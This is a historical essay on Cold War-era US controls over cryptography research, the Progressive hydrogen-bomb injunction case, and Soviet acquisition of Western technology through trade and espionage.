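Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his experts disagreed, on the principle that the agency should err on the side of national security when unsure. He later remarked that the order had helped the inventors advertise their product.

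The NSA then began requiring a board of senior employees to approve any request for a secrecy order. It also reviewed its old orders and canceled 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The House committee welcomed the change but refused to excuse Davida's order as a mid-level mistake, because the law made the head of the agency responsible. Inman's defense also showed how little the orders could achieve, since he said the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent.

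### The NSA and the National Science Foundation

The NSA could also try to influence which research received money. In 1975 a scientist who worked with the agency told the NSF that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers looked for such a law and found none.

On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF's computer research division and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of cryptography research. Fred Weingarten, an NSF program officer, told them that his lawyers had found no directive covering research. One of the officials said they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them proposals for technical comment but would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons. The NSA wrote back thanking the NSF for agreeing to consider "the security implications of grant applications". Weingarten's superior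 told his colleagues that he had not agreed to this.

Reviewing proposals was a poor way to find dangerous research. The NSA had approved an earlier application from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". This problem is common in basic research because applicants often don't know what they will find.

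The main clash came in the summer of 1980, over new proposals from Rivest and Adleman. According to Wallerstein, Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding. On 14 August an NSF official told Adleman that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project because of an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman did not want it because he feared the agency would classify his work or cut off his funds if he resisted.

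Inman told *Science* that the NSF had held back because the NSA wanted to fund the research itself. This was a milder explanation than the one in his letters, where he also objected to publication.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December, but with a new condition. If he thought a result might need classification, he had to tell the foundation and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The White House had meanwhile settled the wider dispute by deciding that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of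 Cryptography Policy* (1996).

### How voluntary review worked

Inman wanted a more general solution. An internal panel had given him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. In October 1978, in the first press interview by an NSA director, he indicated that the agency would like powers over cryptography similar to those over atomic information. That could have made it "born secret". The NSA history says his proposed bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control.

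This left voluntary cooperation as the remaining option. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, used NSF money to set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included representatives of mathematical and computing societies, as well as Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The general counsel asked the others to accept provisionally, without evidence, that publication could endanger the country. None of them sought a security clearance to check this claim. In May the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint before deciding whether it wanted one.

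The group first considered a mandatory plan, under which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, before publication. It rejected this partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It also thought that researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. A draft from September 1980 would still have let a committee advise the NSA on whether the government should try to stop a paper. The final plan left the decision to the author:

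1. The NSA consulted the technical societies about which subjects to cover, and invited authors to submit papers on them.
2. An author sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The director of the NSA chose two members, and the president's science adviser chose three.
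5. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

Gregory Breit's committee had also relied on cooperation in 1940, but its members were physicists, and they reviewed fission papers before journals printed them. Under the new system, the NSA, which wanted secrecy, made the first judgment, and journals could publish without waiting for it. The appeal panel partly offset the NSA's role as first judge, because most of the panel's members were people the agency had not chosen.

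Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it would be very hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly. He had told Congress that microprocessors could turn an almost abstract idea into a working machine overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

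The requirement to explain objections was an improvement on the NSA's earlier practice. In 1980 Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, said that the NSA had caused authors to withhold three articles in three years. One was his own, on how the Poles had broken the German Enigma machine before the war. He had sent the paper to the NSA and waited about three months to be told that publishing it "would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold it back but wanted "a decent reason".

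### The record of voluntary review

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, probably a large share of the field's output, since the field published fewer than 100 a year. The agency rarely objected. It thought that two of the papers affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But these figures don't measure how many worrying papers the field produced, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper.

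The NSA was not fully satisfied with the voluntary system. It disliked the precedent and worried that a journal might print a paper before the agency had finished reviewing it. It most feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would be published despite the system, and it expected this to become more likely as companies drew more researchers into the field.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement depended on unusual conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA understood the research because it used cryptography itself, and few papers caused it difficulty. The Corson panel, which was then deciding whether other fields could copy the arrangement, therefore had a successful but atypical example.

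The first of these conditions did not last. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the review for a decade, until it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had grown so rapidly. By then the field had spread beyond a small group of colleagues, and companies needed codes for ordinary products. The National Research Council nevertheless said in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect. Perhaps nobody had formally abolished it, but few authors were using it. The council also reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, with no apparent lasting effect on academic research.

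### Research money, key lengths and export licenses

The NSA had more lasting influence over what people did with cryptography than over what they published. It started its own program of unclassified research grants and made the first award in fiscal year 1982. Inman also got the Office of Naval Research, which funded university research too, to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The effect is hard to measure because an agency can reject a proposal without giving the real reason.

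The second lever was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards issued in 1977 for unclassified government data and recommended to business. DES used a single secret key, and IBM had designed it. An attacker who knows the method can try every possible key, so the length of the key matters a great deal. Each extra bit, a 0 or a 1, doubles the number of keys:

number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

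An early IBM design had a 128-bit key. By the time the NSA became involved, IBM wanted 64 bits and the agency wanted 48. They compromised on 56, which allowed 256 times as many keys as 48 bits and 1/256 as many as 64. Hellman and Diffie campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost.

In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. The declassified history of the bargaining over the key shows that this denial was misleading at best. But the NSA also suggested changes that strengthened DES against a codebreaking method few outsiders then knew about. Inman later explained that the agency had wanted to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a government determined to break the code.

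Unlike censorship, a standard could limit the strength of the codes companies sold even when stronger methods were already in print, because companies preferred a code that worked with everyone else's equipment. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. But a key of fixed length becomes easier to find as computers improve. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

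Export licensing was the government's third means of control. The government treated cryptographic equipment as a munition, and the NSA gave the State Department a technical opinion on each application. In 1996 most products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed a munitions license unless the State Department transferred them to the Commerce Department. A DES key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A company that wanted to sell a program both at home and abroad had to weaken it for everyone or make two versions.

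The government also tried to permit strong codes while keeping a way to read them. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Almost all the written comments opposed the plan, but officials adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994.

The government loosened the export rules over the next few years. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls at the end of 1996. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. By then American firms were complaining that foreign competitors sold strong encryption freely, and the growth of internet commerce had given ordinary customers a reason to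 want it.

### Were the NSA's fears justified?

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had taken up the published methods much more slowly than he had expected. They encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had forecast, and the damage to national security was smaller than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who did use strong codes often made mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

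Inman's admission that his forecast was wrong is good evidence, because he knew much more about the NSA's successes than any outsider. Still, he was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and the agency has not published figures to check his account against. Nor does the slow uptake of strong codes by foreign buyers prove that the controls were unnecessary, since export licenses and a weak standard may have contributed to the delay. The case against restricting research papers is stronger, because the papers came out and the predicted disaster did not follow.

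Inman also changed his mind about the benefits of the research. He said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies and the government. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that poor protection outside the government could do. Hellman had made much the same argument in 1977, when he told Stanford's lawyer that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security.

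Hellman was less comfortable with how he had made his decision. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had let his ego guide him during the dispute and had not tried hard enough to understand the other side. He would still have done most of the same things, but he thought the same reasoning could have led him to do something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons.

### The secret British discovery

Researchers at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before the academics did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA method, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a close equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method. GCHQ did not put the work to use and kept it secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

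The earlier discoveries by Williamson and Cocks give some support to Inman's 1980 statement that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea the academics had published. The House committee had pointed out that nobody could verify such a claim. But being first did not give the agencies control for long. Diffie and Hellman published two years after Williamson's discovery, and the MIT group rediscovered Cocks's method four years after he found it.

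GCHQ left the methods unused partly because of secrecy and partly because computers in the early 1970s were slow. Even in 1980, public-key systems ran more slowly than DES, and suitable hardware was still several years from wide commercial sale. Secrecy also kept the idea from banks and computer companies, which turned out to need it most.

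## The Progressive case and secrets reconstructed from public sources

Admiral Inman had hoped for powers over cryptography like those the government had over atomic information. Before 1979, every reported court case on the ban against disclosing Restricted Data had involved espionage. In March of that year, the government used the ban against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000.

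The government had dealt with an earlier article without going to court. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed it and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe testified for the government in the *Progressive* case in 1979.

### The article and the injunction

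In 1978 *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. They thought this secrecy kept the public out of the debate over disarmament. Morland had no clearance, and his scientific training consisted of five undergraduate courses. He spent six months piecing together how a hydrogen bomb works. He toured weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Energy Department's permission, and usually told them what he was doing. Some of them may have let classified ideas slip, so his sources may not all have been public.

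Day sent drafts to outside readers. One reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to publish and then sent the draft to the Energy Department. On 27 February 1979 Day submitted the article himself and asked the department to check its accuracy.

According to Judge Robert Warren in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the department's general counsel told the editors on 1 March that the article contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine replied on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the following day. The judge in Madison stepped aside because he was a friend of the magazine. Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, took over and issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March.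 He said he would have to think long and hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", the dictator of Uganda.

At the main hearing on 26 March, Warren relied on written statements from experts, whom neither side could cross-examine. He decided against appointing a panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions. He heard the secret evidence in private. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances so they could see it, but Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could write. Their lawyers therefore could not tell them what was in the secret evidence.

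The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to reach an agreement out of court and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren first tried to settle the dispute by proposing that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge negotiate the deletions within ten days. He also reminded the magazine that much of the press feared the case would do lasting damage to press freedom.

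The proposal failed, and that day the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until a court reaches a final decision. It was the first time an American court had in effect censored the press, according to Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. The article ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. The injunction covered only the Restricted Data in it, but the magazine was not willing to print the article without that data.

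### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government said the core of the article had never been published. It also argued, more broadly, that facts already in public could become secret when someone "synthesized and collated" them. The born-secret doctrine applied even if some of the ideas were Morland's own.

An article compiled from published facts can still reveal information. Suppose that an engineer has to answer five questions to design a machine, and that published sources give two plausible answers to each. There are then 2⁵, or 32, possible designs. An article that gives the right answer to all five questions may contain no new fact, but it rules out the other 31 designs. Warren similarly said that the public literature on the hydrogen bomb suggested several possible designs but never correctly described the type that the United States used.

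The defense argued that if an outsider could assemble the information, other countries could too. It relied on *United States v. Heine*. Around the start of the Second World War, Heine had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, books, catalogs, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. The appeals court ruled in 1945 that the espionage law did not cover this, because anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" the material could lawfully have obtained it. This was a strong precedent for Morland, who had compiled his facts for American readers rather than a foreign power.

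The House Committee on Government Operations reported that the government cited other cases. In one, a researcher studying the assassination of Martin Luther King said he could work out many of the names the government had deleted from its files. The court said that an expert's ability to piece the names together did not make them public. But that case was about whether the government had to release its own records under freedom of information law, so it does not show that the government can stop a private citizen from publishing what he has worked out.

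The experts disagreed about how easily someone could have worked out what was in the article. Theodore Postol, who worked at the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory, said that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. The government replied that the public material "does not compel the derivation" of all the essential principles, according to fragments of the experts' statements in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Both statements could be true, since a physicist might reach the right answer without being sure it was right. Bethe did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew the principles.

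Rathjens's experience supports the government. For years he had challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. But Morland had needed only six months, and a foreign government could assign a team of physicists to the problem. In 1945 the officials behind the Smyth Report had been willing to release some facts that a small team could soon discover.

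Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and he also gave weight to the skill needed to recognize the relevant facts. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But this example also helps the defense, because it shows that a capable scientist abroad could do such work without the article.

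### Warren's argument from irreversible harm

The strongest precedent for the defense was the *Pentagon Papers* case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that the *Progressive* case differed in three ways. The *Pentagon Papers* described events at least three years old, the government had given no convincing reason to expect more than embarrassment, and no specific law had banned their publication. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, forbade disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it let the government ask a court for an injunction.

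He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk".

A court can lift an injunction but cannot recall a published article, which is a good reason to allow a short delay while judges consider the evidence. But Warren compared the two harms without considering how likely each was. By his reasoning, even a tiny probability of nuclear war could outweigh any amount of speech, and the government would win almost every case about nuclear weapons.

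Warren's findings suggest that the probability was low. He acknowledged that a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists, and the article was probably not a "do-it-yourself" guide. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. That would be a real harm, but the country would still have needed years of work and might never have tried. Warren also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. The cost of building one could explain this just as well as secrecy.

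The defense argued that the country was not at war and that the predicted harm was conjecture. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had said that a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Warren thought Morland's article was comparable because a nuclear war could now begin without warning. The comparison is weak because an enemy can act on a sailing date within days, whereas no country could build a hydrogen bomb that quickly, however suddenly it might later use one.

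Warren also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. This seems right for most purposes, but Knoll wanted to show that the secrecy did not work. An article that explained the secret would have been much more persuasive than one that merely claimed an outsider could discover it.

### Similar material appears elsewhere

Within weeks of the injunction, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion* had published articles on how the bomb might work. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a secret weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government admitted that it had declassified this report and another by mistake, but said that the library had removed both from the public shelves as soon as the error was discovered. *The Progressive* said that the public had been able to read them for several years.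 Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), issued on 15 June. He found the newspaper and magazine articles too vague and speculative to count, and ruled that declassifying the reports by mistake did not put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them.

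Warren's treatment of the reports is hard to reconcile with the case he cited, *Knopf v. Colby*. The court in that case held that a leak does not make classified information public, because readers discount rumors but believe an official who is in a position to know. A government weapons report on a library shelf is plainly an official source. Warren had better support for his finding that the magazine had not shown the injunction to be useless, since the reports were no longer on the shelves.

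The court of appeals set its hearing for 10 September, and the magazine asked the U.S. Supreme Court to order an earlier one. The Court refused on 2 July in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), because the defendants had effectively given up any right to a faster hearing. They had spent more than five weeks trying to change Warren's mind, but the Court was not persuaded that this excused the delay. Morland and the editors learned only from the courts that their lawyers had waived that right. The Court did not rule on whether the injunction was constitutional.

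Meanwhile the dispute drew in Chuck Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On 27 August he sent Senator Charles Percy a letter containing a design he had deduced from public sources, with copies to several newspapers. He had not seen Morland's article, and his design was less accurate than Morland's. The Energy Department declared the letter classified and obtained an order to stop *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, from printing it. On 16 September another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it.

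The government then dropped both lawsuits as pointless, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

To get an injunction, the government had to persuade a judge that the article was accurate and important. Without the lawsuit, readers would have had only the word of a freelance writer with little scientific training. In the example of the 32 designs, they would have had one man's guess about which was right. Some of the government's evidence was public, and it showed readers that the guess was substantially correct.

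Scientists at Argonne noticed this almost at once. On 25 April they wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government's statements in the case had revealed information nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Energy Department then classified their letter. *The Daily Californian* printed excerpts on 11 June, and the department obtained a court order against further publication. The newspaper published the whole letter anyway on 13 June.

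The lawsuit also made the subject national news and encouraged other people to look for the secret. The *Sentinel* wrote its articles because of the case. Morland learned more from the proceedings, and a month after his article came out, he published corrections based partly on Hansen's letter and on one of the Los Alamos reports.

The government would also have taken a risk by keeping quiet. Morland's article would have appeared six months earlier, and a country with good physicists could have checked his ideas for itself. But a country without them, which had the most to gain from the article, would have had trouble telling whether it was right.

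There is little evidence that publication did the damage Warren feared. Experts still dispute whether any new country has built a true hydrogen bomb since 1979. This suggests that the main obstacle was not a lack of the information in the article, though the article could still have helped a program that never succeeded or remains secret.

### What the case left undecided

No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. Warren did not discuss it directly, although he did hold that the Atomic Energy Act was neither too vague nor too broad. The House committee thought this holding arguably amounted to tacit acceptance of the doctrine. It also read him as accepting that the government could restrict a compilation of public facts. But he had found that some of the article's concepts were not public, so he did not need to decide whether the government could restrict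 an article if every fact in it was already in print.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that the opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. The precedent is weak because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and because Warren needed to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win to grant a preliminary injunction.

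Several other questions remained open. Warren read the act's ban on communicating Restricted Data as covering publication in a magazine, but two legal scholars had searched the act's history and found nothing to show whether Congress intended this. On appeal the government had gone further and argued that the First Amendment does not protect "technical data" at all. If the courts had agreed, the ruling could have affected scientists far outside nuclear physics.

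In 1980 the press lawyer Floyd Abrams told a House subcommittee that the Atomic Energy Act should exempt information that was already public. He wanted the test to depend on how widely the information was known, whether or not officials had released it. Once material was public, he said, the government could not have it "rebottled as a secret". The Energy Department replied that terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons made the born-secret doctrine as vital as it had been after the war.

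The subcommittee had trouble investigating the case because Warren's order still protected key documents, and officials refused to discuss a matter before the Justice Department. Congress left the doctrine in the law, and it is still unclear whether the government can lawfully forbid an American to publish a nuclear secret worked out from library books.

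## The alarm over Soviet acquisition of Western technology

The government went to court over Howard Morland's article because it explained the principle of the hydrogen bomb. In most industries, though, a rival who understands the principle may still be years from making a working product. In February 1976, a group of executives and officials advising the Pentagon argued that export controls should protect manufacturing know-how ahead of products. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after the group's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments.

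### The Bucy report

Bucy's task force studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics. Most members of its four subcommittees were executives from these industries. All four subcommittees concluded that know-how in design and manufacturing mattered most. A country that learns to make computers, rather than just buying one, can produce as many as it likes and improve on them, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

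The task force ranked 17 ways for technology to move between companies and found that the most effective were those in which the seller worked hardest to teach the buyer. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licenses with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Product sales without operating data, sales literature and trade exhibits ranked near the bottom. An effective transfer usually takes several years, as the buyer asks a question, tries out the answer, runs into a new problem and asks again. The task force thought that reverse engineering, or taking a finished product apart to see how it works, rarely revealed how the maker currently designed and built it.

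Controls could only delay the Soviets, so officials also had to judge how long the delay would last. If Soviet factories used the same basic process as American ones and were two years behind, they would gradually catch up whatever Washington did, so selling them a small improvement might do little harm. But if American firms had jumped to a new process, the task force wanted the government to withhold every key part of it, because few people yet understood it and secrecy could protect a much longer lead.

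The task force wanted strict control of detailed manufacturing instructions, "keystone" machines (the specialized equipment that completes a production line), and products that came with sophisticated operating know-how. It also wanted to free most ordinary products from control and shorten the CoCom list drastically. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 license requests a day and seemed to give routine sales as much attention as dangerous ones. The task force had little faith in a buyer's promise to use a machine only for civilian work, and thought officials should judge the machine by what it could do.

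The Defense Department adopted this approach as interim policy in August 1977, and in 1979 Congress told it to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, explained the reasoning in January 1982 on *High Tech Heist*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He wanted to concentrate on the technology for making computer chips, because the Soviets could buy the chips themselves in a store for $5.

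This change brought universities within reach of the export rules. Universities seldom sell factories or machine tools, but they teach, publish and train visitors, and an explanation to a foreigner already counted as an export. The Bucy report gave only limited grounds for restricting them. It described information that was already widely available as a weak way to transfer technology, and applied research as less important than manufacturing know-how. It did raise concerns about citizens of Communist countries training at advanced American institutes. It also recommended that officials monitor scientific exchanges between governments, although it had not examined these exchanges.

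The ranking rested on the executives' judgment, and the task force admitted that it was "obviously arbitrary". The executives also had a commercial interest in the result, which would have freed much of what their companies exported while restricting knowledge that most companies would not want a competitor to have.

### The CIA's account and Inman's estimate

In April 1982 the CIA published a paper on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It described a program in which legal and illegal methods supported each other. A Soviet state committee first tried to get a technology openly, through trade or a scientific agreement, and turned to the intelligence services if that failed. Dummy companies in the West bought export-controlled equipment and shipped it from country to country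 to hide its destination.

Soviet and East European governments also owned more than 20 firms in the United States and, by the late 1970s, more than 300 in Western Europe. At one of the American firms, Polamco, a vice president was really a Polish intelligence officer. He befriended his neighbor William Bell, a radar engineer with money troubles, and paid him $110,000 over three years for more than 20 secret reports on future weapons.

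The Soviet Union bought some of its most useful Western technology legally. It equipped its Kama truck plant with more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European machinery and technology, and its army used trucks from the plant in Afghanistan.

Admiral Inman did more than anyone else to bring the problem to public attention. By then at the CIA, he released the paper with warnings of a "hemorrhage" of American technology. On 11 May 1982 he told a Senate subcommittee that about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviets had acquired came through Soviet and East European intelligence services. The National Academies pointed out that these services used overt as well as covert methods, so the figure would include even an unclassified report that an intelligence officer ordered by mail. Inman attributed only "a small percentage" to scientists and students, whose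 role the Corson panel was then examining.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* repeats the figure less precisely. It credits about 70 percent of the most significant items to the KGB and the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) alone, leaving out the East Europeans.

### Farewell and the shopping lists

French intelligence had by then found a much better source, Vladimir Vetrov, who worked in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected science and technology. The French code-named him Farewell. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave them about 4,000 secret documents, which showed what Soviet industry had asked for and what it had received. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The Soviets arrested Vetrov in 1982 and later executed him. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

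In September 1985 the American government published the most detailed account of the Soviet program, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The paper named no author, but the CIA probably prepared it. The agency's deputy director for intelligence, Robert Gates, sent out a copy with a note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, remarking that the recipient "may find the graphics and style familiar". The paper did not mention Farewell and said only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Much of the information probably came from his documents, because it included the Soviets' own requests, spending limits and estimates of savings.

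The requests went through the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The process worked like this:

1. Designers in 12 defense industries asked for particular Western documents or pieces of equipment.
2. The VPK approved requests, ranked their importance and allocated money for them.
3. It assigned each request to collectors, such as the KGB, the GRU, the Ministry of Foreign Trade or the Academy of Sciences. The KGB and GRU passed some on to East European services.
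4. The industries evaluated what they received, and the VPK reported each year on how much they had saved.

In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet electronics industry asked for an American machine for testing computer memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design. According to the paper, this saved several hundred man-years of work.

The VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year at that time, and the collectors satisfied about a third of them. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of the requests that were fully satisfied, the Ministry of Foreign Trade met about 15 percent, and the Academy of Sciences and two state committees together met about 20 percent. These figures overlap because collectors sometimes shared a request. The intelligence services had a part in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that the Soviets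 considered most significant, compared with about 5 percent for the Academy and the two committees.

About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified, though companies or governments restricted some of these in other ways. The Soviets therefore gained a great deal from open sources, even though intelligence services obtained most of the material they valued most highly.

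A separate program bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories, often through private smugglers. Richard Mueller, a West German, used more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States to supply computers and chip-making machines. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large American computers to the Soviet Union, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment.

### How much the Soviets saved

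The 1985 paper combined Soviet estimates with American calculations.

| What the Soviets acquired | Claimed saving | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the F-18 fighter's radar | About five years, and research worth $55 million | Soviet officials; American analysts converted the rubles to dollars |
| Western technology for all 12 industries, 1976–1980 | 1.4 billion rubles in research costs | Soviet industries |
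| The part of this that went to the armor and aviation industries | Almost half a billion rubles, or over 100,000 man-years | Soviet industries gave the rubles; American analysts calculated the man-years |
| Information from scientific conferences, late 1970s and early 1980s | Millions of rubles, or roughly 100 man-years | Soviet officials |
| Secret reports from William Bell | Tens of millions of rubles and about five years | Not stated |

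Soviet managers tended to overstate their savings to make their role look more important. The American analysts acknowledged this but still thought the totals were conservative, partly because the totals left out capital costs.

The program may also have cost more than it saved. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases. If it spent all of that from 1976 to 1980, it spent about 2.5 billion rubles to save 1.4 billion on research. It may have spent much less, and Soviet leaders may have thought better weapons were worth the extra cost.

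Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". He said 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited from Western technology each year. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), this technology eliminated or shortened research stages in 27 percent of the projects, started 5 percent, redirected 2 percent, and raised the "technical level" of the remaining 66 percent, which could mean anything from a much better radar to a slightly better part.

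Even so, the paper supplied evidence that the Corson panel had lacked in 1982. The panel knew little about how well Soviet industry absorbed the technology it acquired, and the Soviets' own reports showed that it often did so well. The reports also linked some acquisitions to particular weapons. The F-18 documents, for instance, served as the technical basis for radars on the latest Soviet fighters.

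The 1985 paper also disagreed with Bucy's task force, which had wanted to free most products from control and thought reverse engineering seldom worked. The paper concluded that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting know-how, because most Soviet requests were for equipment and the Soviets copied a lot of it. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers had copied the equivalent American part number.

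The two views conflict less than they seem to. By the time a country has copied a chip, the chip's designer may have moved on to a better one. The Soviets also needed machines to make their copies, and over about ten years they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. According to the paper, this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. Bucy's task force had wanted to keep strict controls on this kind of equipment. The paper also predicted that copying would become much harder as chips grew more complex.

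### Controls reach scientific meetings

The government had begun to apply export controls to scientific meetings before either of these papers appeared. In February 1980 the Commerce Department warned the organizers of a conference on bubble memory in Santa Barbara, California, that admitting Soviet-bloc scientists could amount to an unlicensed export. Bubble memory stores computer data as tiny magnetized spots in a thin film. The organizers withdrew the scientists' invitations.

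The 1985 paper listed bubble memory among the Soviets' acquisitions and said they had applied it to tactical missiles. But keeping a few people out of a lecture hall could do little more than delay the spread of results that the speakers meant to publish.

In February 1981, the presidents of five universities protested to the secretaries of state, defense and commerce. Donald Kennedy of Stanford, who wrote the letter, complained that officials were extending export controls "from things to ideas". They had asked universities to keep track of foreign scholars, limit graduate students' access to research projects, and in some cases delay publishing unclassified research. Kennedy thought this would damage research and training. If a technology was that sensitive, he said, the government could classify it, and universities could then decide whether to do the work.

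Brady and Kennedy debated this on the MacNeil/Lehrer program. Brady said the government was concerned with only a handful of students from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Kennedy replied that none of the Commerce Department inquiries behind the letter had involved a Soviet exchange student. If he was right, the department was asking universities to restrict many more people than the ones it was worried about.

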